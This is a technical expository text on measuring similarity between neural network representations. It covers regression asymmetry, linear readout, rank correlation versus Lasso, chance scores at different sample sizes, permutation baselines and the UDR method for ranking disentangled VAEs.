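With one dimension on each side, R² is the same in both directions because it equals the squared correlation, which is symmetric. With several dimensions, R² can differ greatly between directions. Suppose network A has two independent dimensions and network B has the same two plus 98 others that are independent of them. Linear regression from B to A predicts every dimension of A perfectly, so the average R² is 1. Regression from A to B predicts two of B's 100 dimensions perfectly and the rest not at all, so the average R² is 0.02.

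Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found this asymmetry in two-layer linear networks, where many settings of the weights compute the same function. Some settings pass only the task-relevant part of the input to the hidden layer, while others also pass irrelevant parts. Linear regression from hidden layers with the irrelevant parts to those without them worked well. Regression in the reverse direction gave the lowest R² of all, even when both networks computed the same function. The irrelevant parts add independent dimensions to the hidden layer, and weighted sums of a few dimensions cannot reproduce a larger number of independent ones.

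The direction of the regression can decide whether an experiment works. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes training networks to solve a task while penalising their similarity to a reference network. The penalty measures how well the new network predicts the reference, which extra activity in the new network can't lower. If it measured how well the reference predicts the new network, training could push it close to zero by keeping a version of the reference solution in part of the new network's activity and filling the rest with activity irrelevant to the task.

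*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) combines the two directions into a single score using their harmonic mean, 2R₁R₂/(R₁ + R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the average explained variances. For networks A and B, with values of 0.02 and 1, the ordinary mean is 0.51 and the harmonic mean is 0.04. The harmonic mean makes it harder for a very broad representation to score well just by containing everything. It does not show which network contains more, so both directions are worth reporting alongside it.

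### The argument from linear readout

The main argument for linear predictability is that networks themselves read their representations through weighted sums. A fully connected layer multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W, adds constants β and applies a nonlinearity σ. For any invertible matrix M,

σ(XW + β) = σ((XM)(M⁻¹W) + β)

The left side is the original network. On the right, the matrix M mixes the dimensions and the next layer's weights undo the mixing, so the output is identical. If a target dimension is a weighted sum of source dimensions, a single neuron in the source's next layer could compute it before applying its nonlinearity. Linear predictability therefore measures the information the next layer can use immediately, whether it is in one dimension or spread across a hundred.

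In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show that CKA and CCA, two common measures of similarity between whole representations, give the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two representations over a range of decoding tasks.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) apply the readout argument to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. An attention head copies information between positions in a text by multiplying activations by fixed matrices, and another matrix turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token. Saurez and colleagues prove that any feature read through such a linear step must occupy the same subspace in every context. This holds because a weighted sum depends only on the part of the activations along its weight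 vector. The theorem doesn't establish which features a model encodes this way.

In their own experiment, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The new layer reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, compared with about 20% for a linear classifier trained on the same activations. In some other runs, the linear classifier succeeded too, and these were exactly the runs in which the model arranged its numbers on circles. A nonlinear layer can evidently use information in the activations that linear regression would miss. Ordinary transformers also have such layers, since their MLPs apply a nonlinearity to weighted sums of the residual stream.

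Information with an R² of 0 at one layer may be linearly available at the next. For example, if x is symmetric about zero, a linear regression on x predicts its absolute value |x| no better than the mean does. But two ReLU neurons can compute max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), which sum to |x|. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reports that classes become steadily easier to separate linearly in deeper layers, and attributes this to the linear step at the output.

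A linear readout can also fail when the information is present. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) discusses work by Bürger and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers to distinguish true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The classifiers worked well on early to middle layers. In later layers, the information had either disappeared or was no longer linearly separable, and a linear classifier's failure doesn't show which. The readout argument therefore supports treating a high R² as evidence of what the next layer can use, but gives much less reason to treat a low R² as evidence that the information is absent.

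### Does a free linear map ignore the axes?

Khosla and Williams object that the readout argument leaves out nonlinearities such as ReLU, which can make individual axes meaningful. They also found that convolutional image networks matched each other better along their original axes than after a random rotation, even when the networks had different architectures or training images. Linear regression would treat the original and rotated axes as equivalent.

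Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, reply that linear agreement can force the axes to match. Their theorem applies when an exact linear map (with added constants) relates two networks' activations just before the nonlinearity, and another such map relates them at the next layer. A ReLU neuron's output has a kink where its input crosses zero. Linear maps can't create or remove kinks, so a kink that affects the next layer of one network must have a counterpart in the other. The share of matching axes is then at least the minimum number of axes the task requires divided by the layer's width, so if a task requires 60 axes and the layer has 100, at least 60% must match.

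The guarantee is strong only for networks with little spare width. Yamins and Nayebi also give versions for approximate agreement, but it isn't clear how far these apply in practice. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025, with Yamins as a co-author) compared copies of an image network trained from different random weights. The network's nonlinearity was softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU. Before the nonlinearity, activations in the same layer of two copies were close to linearly related. After it, ridge regression predicted one copy's activations from the other's only moderately well in the middle layers. Inverting softplus, applying a linear map and reapplying softplus gave substantially better predictions. These extra steps would have been unnecessary if every axis had matched, so many axes probably did not match.

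This suggests that regression between networks with elementwise nonlinearities should use the activations from before the nonlinearity, if they are available. A poor fit between activations taken after the nonlinearity may be due more to the activation function than to a difference in what the networks learned.

### Does it hide real differences?

The other objection is that a free linear map can make different networks look alike. Kornblith and colleagues tested this with ten copies of a ten-layer image network. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear regression was correct 45.4% of the time. CCA, which allows a free linear mix on both sides, was correct 1.4% or 10.6% of the time, depending on how they summarised it. CKA, which allows rotations but not arbitrary linear mixes, was correct 99.3% of the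 time.

*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) illustrates how a fitted map can create similarity. Before fitting, the tables of distances between pictures in different vision models typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5. After a linear transformation fitted each model to human odd-one-out choices, the models resembled one another closely. Braun and colleagues report that a high R² doesn't imply that two networks compute the same function. In their linear networks, R² was only slightly higher on average between networks that computed the same function than between networks that computed different ones. R² depended mainly on how much irrelevant input the hidden layers carried.

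Stricter matching can reveal some of the differences that regression misses. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with recordings from three visual pathways in the human brain. Ridge regression from the classifiers to the brain ranked the classifiers similarly for all three pathways. With soft matching, convolutional networks scored higher than transformers for the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, and the classifiers resembled this pathway more than the other two. That agrees with neuroscientists' expectations, but there was no independent way to check which measure was right.

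Thobani and colleagues tested whether a measure rates the same brain area in two individuals as more similar than different areas. Ridge regression did better than soft matching on this test in both mice and humans, and it also predicted responses more accurately. A very strict measure fails the test because it finds too little similarity even between the same area in two individuals. In the human data, regressions with a Lasso penalty also did worse than ridge on both the test and prediction accuracy. Thobani and colleagues then repeated Khosla and Williams's comparison using ridge regression in both directions between model and brain, and it separated the models more strongly than soft matching did. Much of regression's apparent failure to distinguish the models in that comparison came from predicting only from model to brain.

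Thobani and colleagues' regression was quite different from the one behind Kornblith and colleagues' 45.4%, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Kornblith and colleagues used no penalty and measured the fit on the same images they used to find the weights, so overfitting may explain part of the failure. Thobani and colleagues used ridge regression and scored it on new inputs. Their test also concerns whole areas, and a measure can identify the same area in two brains perfectly without finding a counterpart for any single neuron.

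Fitting several maps to the same pair of networks shows how much a score depends on the flexibility of the map. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) aligns representations first by reordering dimensions and flipping their signs, then by a rotation with one common scale, and then by unrestricted least squares, measuring the remaining error each time. If the error drops sharply when the map may rotate, the two networks share a space but use different axes. If it drops only under least squares, they also differ in how strongly they represent different directions in that space, a difference that R² alone would not reveal.

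## How many inputs each measure needs

Two networks that have learned nothing in common still show some agreement on any finite set of inputs. This chance agreement depends on the number of inputs and the number of dimensions the measure can search or combine. As layers get wider, chance scores rise slowly for pairwise correlation and quickly for regression.

### The standard error of a correlation

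If two dimensions are unrelated, every way of pairing the values in one column with the values in the other is equally likely. The correlation averages zero over all these pairings, and its standard deviation is

SE = 1/√(n − 1)

When two columns of n values are paired at random, their correlation has variance 1/(n − 1). If both columns are centred and scaled to length one, the correlation is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ. Each vᵢ has an average square of 1/n under random pairing, so the variances of the products add up to 1/n. The products are also slightly dependent, because each value of v appears only once, and this raises the total to 1/(n − 1). The result holds for both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients, with or without ties, because the argument uses only the columns' mean and length.

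This standard error is about 0.03 at 1,000 inputs and 0.01 at 10,000. Chance correlations usually fall within two standard errors of zero, so a correlation of 0.05 could easily be chance at 1,000 inputs but is very unlikely to be at 10,000. Scores computed from different numbers of inputs, as in the two versions of UDR, therefore have different noise levels.

Estimating a strong correlation to a given precision takes fewer inputs than estimating a weak one. For normal data with a true Pearson correlation of r, the standard error is about (1 − r²)/√n. A 95% confidence interval with a total width of 0.1 takes about 1,540 inputs if the true correlation is 0, 860 if it is 0.5 and 200 if it is 0.8. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2000) proposes an improved standard error for Spearman's correlation and reports that a two-stage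 approximation gives accurate sample sizes.

Whether Spearman's or Pearson's coefficient needs more inputs depends on the tails of the data. In *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, De Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016) simulated normal data at 25 sample sizes from 5 to 1,000, with 100,000 samples at each. With a true Pearson correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of Spearman's coefficient was only about 0.7% larger than that of Pearson's. Xu and colleagues calculated an efficiency of 0.91 for weak correlations because they converted Spearman's coefficient into an estimate of Pearson's. Near zero, Spearman's coefficient changes only 0.95 times as much as Pearson's, so the conversion scales up both the coefficient and its noise.

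With heavy-tailed data, Spearman's coefficient varies less than Pearson's, because the variance of Pearson's depends on fourth powers of the values. De Winter and colleagues drew samples from real psychological datasets and report that choosing Spearman's could reduce the standard deviation by about 20%. Matching that reduction with Pearson's would take about 1.6 times as many inputs. (In their abstract, they state that doubling the sample reduces the standard deviation by 41%, but it shrinks with the square root of the sample size, which gives 29%.) Rank correlation may therefore need fewer inputs for dimensions with occasional very large activations.

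Both coefficients also underestimate the true correlation when there are very few inputs. For example, normal data with a true Pearson correlation of 0.8 have a true Spearman correlation of 0.79. With five inputs, formulas from de Winter and colleagues give an average Pearson coefficient of 0.75 and an average Spearman coefficient of 0.69. With 20 inputs, the averages are 0.79 and 0.76. The bias is negligible at 1,000 inputs.

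### The best of many chance correlations

The standard error above applies to two dimensions chosen in advance. Matching methods pick the best of many candidates, which raises the score even when every candidate is unrelated.

For large n, the probability that one chance correlation exceeds a value t is roughly e^(−nt²/2). With m candidates, the expected number above t is therefore roughly m·e^(−nt²/2). This falls to one when

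t = √(2 ln m / n)

At 1,000 inputs, the formula gives a strongest chance correlation of 0.07 for 10 candidates and 0.14 for 16,384. These values are slightly high; for absolute correlations, the exact averages are about 0.06 and 0.13. For a search of the whole similarity matrix between two layers of 16,384 dimensions, the strongest chance correlation is about 0.20.

Averaging over many dimensions doesn't remove this effect. If each of 1,000 dimensions has a best match of about 0.13 by chance, the average is also about 0.13 and varies little between repetitions. The small error bar can make this average look like a reliable finding.

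More inputs help, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the width. Reducing the formula's value to 0.05 takes about 1,800 inputs for 10 candidates and 7,800 for 16,384. Choosing the partners on one set of inputs and measuring their correlations on another also helps, as de Varda and colleagues did with language models. The correlation of an unrelated pair then averages zero on the new inputs, regardless of the number of candidates.

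### A random encoder

Joshi and colleagues tested for this kind of inflation in measures that compare learned dimensions with known factors of the data. One is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches dimensions one-to-one with factors and averages the absolute correlations of the matched pairs. They replaced the trained network with a random encoder, which gives every dimension a random value between 0 and 1 regardless of the input. Any useful measure should score this encoder near zero. They varied the number of dimensions, m, relative to both the number of inputs, n, and the number of factors.

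The table shows the reported scores for the Pearson version of MCC with equal numbers of dimensions and factors. The formula's values in the comparison are for ten dimensions.

| Dimensions per input (m/n) | √(2 ln m / n) for m = 10 | Reported MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

A score of 0.83 would normally suggest that a network had recovered the factors well. The theoretical argument also applies to Spearman's version, since its standard error is the same when there is no association. Normally distributed random values gave almost the same results as uniform ones.

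The two regression-based measures did better. R² stayed near zero at every combination, because Joshi and colleagues computed it on inputs they had not used for fitting. The DCI disentanglement score, which measures how far each dimension helps to predict only one factor, rose moderately when inputs were scarce, especially with few dimensions per factor. Joshi and colleagues suggest that Lasso selects a few useless dimensions by chance. The score measures how concentrated the weights are, not how well they predict, so a useless dimension with a single chance weight counts as perfectly specialised.

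The reported MCC values are hard to explain in full. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap between these values and the formula's predictions to the small number of dimensions and to heavier tails in small samples. But a correlation can't exceed 1, and for normal data its distribution has lighter tails in small samples. With ten dimensions and 20 inputs, the best of ten chance correlations averages only about 0.4, and one-to-one matching can't average more than that. Something else in the set-up probably raised the score to 0.83. The direction of the effect is clear, but the exact figures are a poor guide to other experiments.

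Joshi and colleagues' rule of thumb, that MCC is unreliable above one dimension per ten inputs, has a similar problem. The chance score depends on the logarithm of the number of dimensions, so a fixed ratio of dimensions to inputs doesn't give a fixed chance score. Ten dimensions on 100 inputs just meet the rule and have a chance score of about 0.21. A language model layer with 4,096 dimensions on 400 inputs has about 100 times as many dimensions per input as the rule allows, yet its chance score is about 0.20. With the 40,960 inputs needed to meet the rule, its chance score would be 0.02. They also advise reporting a random encoder's score for the same numbers of dimensions, factors and inputs, which is safer than any fixed ratio.

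When a representation does encode the factors, correlation needs fewer inputs than regression to give stable scores. In a test with five factors, Joshi and colleagues found that both versions of MCC were stable by 100 inputs in most settings, while R² and DCI disentanglement needed about 500. The worst case was R² at 50 inputs when each dimension was a nonlinear function of one factor. Its standard deviation was about 0.35, compared with less than 0.01 for the correlation measures. With few inputs, a matched correlation can therefore be consistently too high, while a held-out R² can avoid that inflation but be too noisy to use.

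### What useless predictors do to R²

If a least-squares regression is scored on the same inputs that determined its weights, useless predictors raise R² much faster than they raise the best correlation. After centring, a target dimension is a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and p predictors span a p-dimensional part of that space. Kornblith and colleagues write R² as the share of the target's squared length that lies in the part the predictors span. A target that points in a random direction has, on average, an equal share of its squared length along each of the n − 1 axes, so the expected value is

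R² = p/(n − 1)

With 1,000 inputs, a linear regression on 100 predictors unrelated to the target gives an R² of about 0.10 on those inputs. With 999 predictors, the predictors and the intercept span the whole space, so the regression fits every point exactly, whatever the target is.

Testing on held-out inputs solves this problem, because chance patterns in the fitting inputs don't recur in the held-out ones, so weights fitted to those patterns only add error. The table compares the results for 1,000 fitting inputs and independent, normally distributed predictors that carry no information about the target.

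| Number of dimensions | Best chance correlation | R² on fitting inputs | R² on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| 900 | 0.12 | 0.90 | −9.2 |

Overfitting therefore doesn't inflate held-out R², but held-out R² can understate similarity. Suppose the best possible weights on 500 source dimensions would explain half of a target's variance. With 1,000 fitting inputs, least squares gives an average R² of about 0.75 on those inputs and about 0 on new ones. With 10,000, it gives about 0.53 on the fitting inputs and 0.47 on new ones. A large gap between the two values is a sign that the regression needs more inputs, a stronger penalty or both.

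How much a penalty helps depends on how the source network distributes the information. If the 500 dimensions in this example contribute equally, ridge regression with the best penalty reaches a held-out R² of about 0.29 with 1,000 fitting inputs. If one dimension contains all the information, Lasso reaches about 0.49, close to the true value of 0.5. The strongest chance correlation between the target and the useless dimensions is about 0.11, so a Lasso penalty of that size removes nearly all of them. It also shrinks the useful weight from 0.71 to 0.60, but this lowers R² only slightly.

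Regression can need very different numbers of inputs for two networks that carry the same information. When inputs are scarce, a low held-out R² may mean only that the source network spreads the information over many dimensions. To check this, one can repeat the regression with increasing numbers of fitting inputs and see whether the score is still rising.

Choosing the penalty, λ, requires a separate set of inputs. If an analyst tries many values of λ and reports the best score on the test inputs, the search inflates that score, just as searching for the best partner does. To avoid this, the analyst can use one set of inputs to fit the weights, another to choose λ and a third to compute R².

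### More dimensions than inputs

The exact fit with 999 predictors is one case of a more general result. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure invariant to all invertible linear maps gives the same score to all full-rank representations whose width is at least the number of inputs.

The proof is short. Let X and Y be tables with n rows and p columns, where p is at least n and neither table has redundant rows. Add p − n rows to X, all perpendicular to its existing rows and independent of one another, to make an invertible square matrix X′. Extend Y to Y′ in the same way. Then A = X′⁻¹Y′ is an invertible matrix, and the first n rows of X′A = Y′ give

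XA = Y

If Y = XA for some invertible matrix A, a measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps must give X and Y the same score against any other representation. This holds even if X comes from a trained network and Y is a table of random numbers.

Least-squares R² is unchanged by invertible linear maps of the source, but not of the target in general. If the source has enough dimensions relative to the number of inputs, a linear fit predicts any target perfectly on the inputs used for fitting. CCA is unchanged by invertible linear maps of either representation, so it has the same problem when either one is that wide.

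Wide layers are common. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 dimensions if each position counts separately, while CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has only 50,000 training images. Kornblith and colleagues call it somewhat unnatural for a similarity measure to need more examples than the network needed for training.

When there are more dimensions than inputs, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly but make different predictions on new inputs. Held-out data alone therefore isn't enough, and the analyst also needs a rule for choosing among the weights. Ridge regression penalizes large weights. Its score therefore depends on the scales of the source dimensions, which are irrelevant under the readout argument, and the theorem no longer applies.

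The theorem doesn't apply to pairwise correlation, because mixing the dimensions changes the correlations. For the convolutional layer with 65,536 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the highest correlation expected by chance is only about 0.15. This is an advantage when inputs are scarce, but it doesn't help if the two networks encode the same information in different mixtures of dimensions.

### When inputs are not independent

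All these calculations assume independent inputs, as does the analysis by Joshi and colleagues. Tokens from one document and frames from one video are usually not independent. In an extreme case, copying each of 100 images ten times produces a table with 1,000 rows and leaves every correlation unchanged, but the formula then gives a standard error of 0.03 when the correct value is still 0.10.

Neighbouring video frames are imperfect copies. Let a be the correlation between successive values of one dimension, and b the same quantity for the other. If these correlations fade steadily with distance, the standard error for two unrelated dimensions is approximately

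SE = √( (1 + ab) / (n(1 − ab)) )

With a = b = 0.9, 1,000 frames give a standard error of 0.10, about the same as 105 independent images. The largest of 16,384 chance correlations rises from 0.14 to about 0.43. With a = b = 0.99, the 1,000 frames are equivalent to only about ten independent images. Using ranks doesn't solve this problem, because a slowly changing dimension has slowly changing ranks.

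Dependence between inputs also makes held-out tests less reliable. If an analyst assigns frames at random, frame 57 of a video may be used for fitting and frame 58 for testing. A regression that has memorised the first will do well on the second without finding a general relation. It is better to assign each video or document entirely to the fitting set or the test set. The number of documents is then a more conservative estimate of sample size than the number of tokens.

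### Training-set size

The number of evaluation inputs determines how precisely one can measure the similarity of two given networks. The number of training examples affects the networks, so it can change their true similarity. Papers often use n for both quantities.

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied training-set size. In their synthetic experiments, they trained identical networks on independent noisy datasets from the same source and compared the networks' representations on 10,000 test inputs. Their measure uses ranks of distances between inputs to assess how well an input's nearest neighbour in one representation predicts which inputs are close in the other. It therefore differs from both rank correlation between dimensions and regression.

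For a linear network with one hidden layer, they also derived a correlation that can be compared with the measures in this section. After training from small initial weights, every hidden unit in their model is a multiple of one signal. The correlation between the signals of two networks is

ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1

Here S is the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise), and α is the number of training examples divided by the number of input variables. The derivation assumes that the two training sets vary along the same directions, but simulation results matched its predictions.

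With 200 input variables and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, the correlation is 0.36 for 100 training examples and 0 for 200. It then rises to 0.83 for 400 and 0.98 for 2,000. The low point is at the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly and its weights are most sensitive to noise. The hidden signals in this model are normally distributed, so Spearman's coefficient and R² would also fall to zero there, regardless of the number of evaluation inputs.

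Networks with ReLU units also had their lowest alignment near the threshold, although it didn't reach zero. Umar and Laio found the same pattern in image classifiers trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, with some labels randomly replaced to add noise. Less noise gave higher alignment at every training-set size. In the linear model, networks trained on data with different noise levels could have the same test error but different alignment, so alignment did not depend on accuracy alone.

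The number of trained networks matters as well as the number of inputs. A score from one pair of networks can't show how much another training run would change the result, however many inputs are used. Kornblith and colleagues compared ten networks of each type, which make 45 pairs. Because each network appears in nine of these pairs, they estimated uncertainty with a jackknife, which repeats the calculation with one network left out at a time.

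### Permutation baselines

The formulas for chance scores become inaccurate when activations are very uneven. Suppose a sparse feature responds with the same strength to 10 of 1,000 inputs, and we look for its best match among 16,384 unrelated features that are equally sparse. The formula gives a best chance correlation of 0.14. But two such features have a correlation of 0.29 if they share three active inputs, and the probability that at least one candidate shares that many with the original feature is about 74%.

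A permutation baseline measures the chance score directly. It shuffles the rows of one network's table, so that each row is paired with the other network's response to a different input, and then repeats the whole comparison. Because each row moves as a unit, shuffling keeps the distribution of every dimension and the correlations within each network, and removes only the correspondence between inputs. A random encoder with uniform or normal values keeps neither the distributions nor the correlations. If many of a network's dimensions are near-duplicates, for example, it has fewer independent chances of a lucky match than its width suggests, and a random encoder of the same width would overstate the chance score.

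The repetition has to include every step that could exploit chance, such as the search for partners or the choice of λ. If B shuffles produce k scores at least as high as the real one, the usual estimate of the p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. The average shuffled score is often more informative than the p-value. With 10,000 independent inputs, a correlation of 0.05 between two dimensions chosen in advance will exceed almost every shuffled score, but its R² is only 0.0025.

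When the inputs are tokens or frames, shuffling single rows destroys the dependence between neighbours and makes the chance score too low. One can instead swap whole documents of equal length. For a long video, one can shift one network's sequence by a random number of frames, wrapping the frames at the end back to the start.

Testing whether training made two networks similar requires a comparison with untrained networks on the same inputs. A permutation baseline isn't enough, because two untrained networks can score above it just by both responding to brightness. Kornblith and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks using CKA. Networks trained on two different image collections had similar early layers, and they resembled untrained networks much less.

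## Ranking disentangled models with both measures

The study by Duan and colleagues is the most direct comparison of rank correlation and Lasso regression, because they applied both to the same trained models for the same purpose. They wanted to pick the most disentangled models from a large set without knowing the data's true factors. Disentanglement varies widely with the training settings, and between models trained with the same settings. The usual disentanglement scores compare a model with labelled factors, which most datasets lack, so their method, UDR, compares each model with other trained models.

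### Why good copies should agree

The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) turns an image into a mean and a variance for each latent unit, and the decoder rebuilds the image from values drawn at random from those distributions. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rises as the decoder rebuilds the image x more accurately from the latent values z. The second uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to penalise the encoder's distribution q for departing from a fixed standard normal distribution p. The standard VAE has β = 1, and the β-VAE uses larger values to encourage disentanglement.

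If a latent unit improves the reconstruction by less than it costs in penalty, training pushes it back to the standard normal distribution for every image. It has then switched off and carries no information. The state in which many latents have switched off is the "polarised regime", and the explanation of disentanglement by Rolinek and colleagues applies to it. Take a table J with one row per pixel and one column per latent, showing how fast each pixel changes as each latent changes, near a given image. In the polarised regime, training pushes the columns of J to be perpendicular to one another. Any such table can be factored as

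J = U Σ Vᵀ

where V describes a rotation of the latents, Σ a stretch along each axis and U a rotation into pixel space. If the columns of J are perpendicular, V does no more than reorder the latents and flip some signs. In an entangled model V is a real rotation, and nothing leads two copies to the same one. Duan and colleagues borrow the opening of *Anna Karenina* for this: disentangled representations are all alike, while each entangled one is entangled in its own way.

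The argument requires the factors to change the picture by different amounts. If two of them change the pixels by exactly the same amount, V is no longer unique, and a rotation of the two latents is as good as the original. Horizontal and vertical position change the pixels by nearly the same amount when the shape is symmetrical.

One of the six model classes, DIP-VAE-I, also fails to meet the argument's main condition. It has an extra training term that discourages latents from switching off, and Duan and colleagues found that it never entered the polarised regime. In the other five classes, an average of 2.95 of the ten latents had switched off. Duan and colleagues report that UDR still works for DIP-VAE-I, but their support for this is only empirical.

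### From a similarity matrix to a score

UDR has four steps:

1. Train models with H different settings, and S copies of each from different random starting weights.
2. For each model, choose P other copies with the same settings.
3. Compute a similarity score between the model and each of the P copies.
4. Take the median of the P scores as the model's UDR.

The third step starts with the encoder's means for a common set of images, so each latent unit gives one column of numbers. The Spearman version fills the similarity matrix with absolute rank correlations. The Lasso version predicts each latent of one model from all the latents of the other, after standardising them, and fills the matrix with the absolute weights. (The objective that Duan and colleagues print is a multi-task Lasso, which would keep or drop a source latent for all targets together if one fitted them jointly. They describe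 a separate regression for each target, and the objective then reduces to ordinary Lasso.)

Let R(a, b) be the similarity between latent a of the first model and latent b of the second. Let m_a be the largest value in row a and m_b the largest in column b. The score for the pair is

UDR = [ Σ_b I(b) · m_b² / Σ_a R(a, b) + Σ_a I(a) · m_a² / Σ_b R(a, b) ] / (d₁ + d₂)

Here I is 1 for an informative latent and 0 for any other, and d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of informative latents in the two models. Each latent's contribution can be read as the product of m, the strength of its best match, and m divided by the sum, the share of its total similarity that belongs to that match. A latent contributes fully only if it has a strong match and no other similar latents.

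As in semi-matching, two latents may pick the same partner, but dividing by the sum mostly corrects for this. If two latents in one model duplicate a single latent in the other, the duplicates contribute 1 each and the single latent contributes 0.5, so the pair of models scores 2.5/3, or 0.83.

A latent counts as informative if the average KL divergence between its distribution and the standard normal exceeds 0.01. This threshold is low. Suppose a latent has a total variance of 1, and a share v of it comes from differences between images. If the encoder variance is the same for every image, the average KL divergence is −½ ln(1 − v), which reaches 0.01 when v is about 0.02. The latent is therefore informative if more than about 2% of its variance depends on the image. Duan and colleagues call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, but they found that latents usually fall well above or well below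 it.

### Two latents, three comparisons

Suppose the first model has two independent, normally distributed latents a and b. The table gives its UDR against three other models, assuming unlimited inputs and no Lasso penalty.

| Latents of the second model | Spearman version | Lasso version |
|---|---|---|
| b and −a | 1 | 1 |
| (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| a³ and b³ | 1 | 0.77 |

In the first row, every row and column of the similarity matrix has one entry of 1 and one of 0. Each of the four latents contributes 1²/1, and dividing the total of 4 by 2 + 2 gives a score of 1. In the second row, the 45-degree rotation, all four rank correlations are 0.69. Each latent contributes 0.69²/(0.69 + 0.69) = 0.35, so the average is also 0.35. The Lasso weights are 0.71, which gives almost the same result. A rotation that spreads each factor evenly over k latents lowers the Lasso score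 to 1/k^1.5, which is 0.125 for k = 4.

The R² of 1 for the rotation does not affect the score, because the Lasso version uses only the weights. When the predictors are uncorrelated, as they are here, these weights are Pearson correlations shrunk towards zero by the penalty λ. A VAE's training encourages independent latents, so its Lasso weights should often be close to these shrunken correlations. In effect, one version of UDR uses Spearman's coefficient and the other uses Pearson's with the small values removed, so the two differ much less than rank correlation and linear predictability do in general. The remaining difference appears in the third row, where the Lasso version loses 0.23 because the cubes are not linearly related to the originals.

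Missing factors affect the score less than rotation does. Suppose one model has learned horizontal and vertical position, and the other has learned size as well. The four position latents, two in each model, contribute 1 each and the size latent contributes almost nothing, so the score is 4/5. If neither model has learned size, the score is 1. A pair of models can therefore have a higher UDR when fewer factors have been learned.

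### The experiment

Duan and colleagues tested six classes of VAE. The β-VAE and CCI-VAE give the KL term more weight. FactorVAE and TC-VAE penalise statistical dependence among the latents, and two versions of DIP-VAE penalise differences between the latents' overall distribution and an independent one. Each class had six settings, with 50 copies per setting on each of three datasets, for a total of 5,400 models. The datasets were dSprites, 3D Shapes and 3D Cars, a collection of car images with incomplete labels.

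"Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning" compares UDR's ranking of 3,600 models with the rankings from four supervised metrics. The models were trained on dSprites and 3D Shapes, datasets whose factors are known. Two of the metrics hold one factor fixed while the others vary, and test whether the fixed factor can be identified from the latents. The β-VAE metric does this with a linear classifier, and the FactorVAE metric uses the latent that varies least. The other two metrics are the mutual information gap (MIG), which measures how much more information the best latent carries about a factor than the second-best does, and DCI disentanglement.

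They also tried an all-to-all version of UDR, which compares each model with models from every setting, not just its own. To limit the computation, they used only ten copies per setting, or 60 models for each class and dataset. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between UDR's ranking and the supervised rankings.

| Partners | UDR with Lasso | UDR with Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings | 0.54 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.07 |
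| All settings | 0.60 ± 0.11 | 0.59 ± 0.10 |

The supervised metrics agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.67 ± 0.2, so UDR could hardly have agreed with all of them much more closely. This is a good result for a method that uses no labels.

The two measures are close to tied. The Lasso version scores 0.01 higher in both rows, far less than the reported spreads. The spreads overstate the uncertainty in this difference, because both versions ranked the same models, but 0.01 is still tiny. Duan and colleagues also give separate correlations with MIG for the β-VAE, TC-VAE and DIP-VAE, on both datasets and with both choices of partners. Of these 12 cases, Lasso had the higher correlation in six, Spearman in four, and two were ties. The largest gap was 0.07. For DIP-VAE, Spearman had the higher correlation in three cases and tied in the fourth. If the measures do differ, which one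 does better seems to depend on the model class.

Even the lead of 0.01 can't be attributed to the choice of measure alone, because Duan and colleagues computed the Lasso weights from 10,000 images and the Spearman correlations from 1,000. Chance correlations are small at either sample size, but UDR divides by the sum of a whole row or column, so they add up and lower the score. Suppose two models have ten informative latents each and match perfectly. Every latent then has one similarity of 1 and nine chance values, and the Spearman version of UDR is about 0.81 with 1,000 images and 0.93 with 10,000. Lasso sets most of the chance values to zero, which fits Duan and colleagues' remark that the Lasso matrices often look cleaner, though the extra images must also contribute.

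The noise lowers the scores of most good models by similar amounts, so it probably changes the ranking less than the scores. But it puts the Spearman version at a disadvantage, and equal samples may well remove the gap. A better test would use the same images for both versions and add a third version with plain Pearson correlations, to separate the effect of the ranks from the effect of the penalty.

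Duan and colleagues focused on the Lasso version in the rest of the paper because it did slightly better. In practice, the number of partners each model is compared with matters more than the choice of measure. For β-VAEs on dSprites, UDR's correlation with the β-VAE metric was 0.51 ± 0.07 with five partners per model, 0.60 with 20 and 0.61 ± 0.01 with 45.

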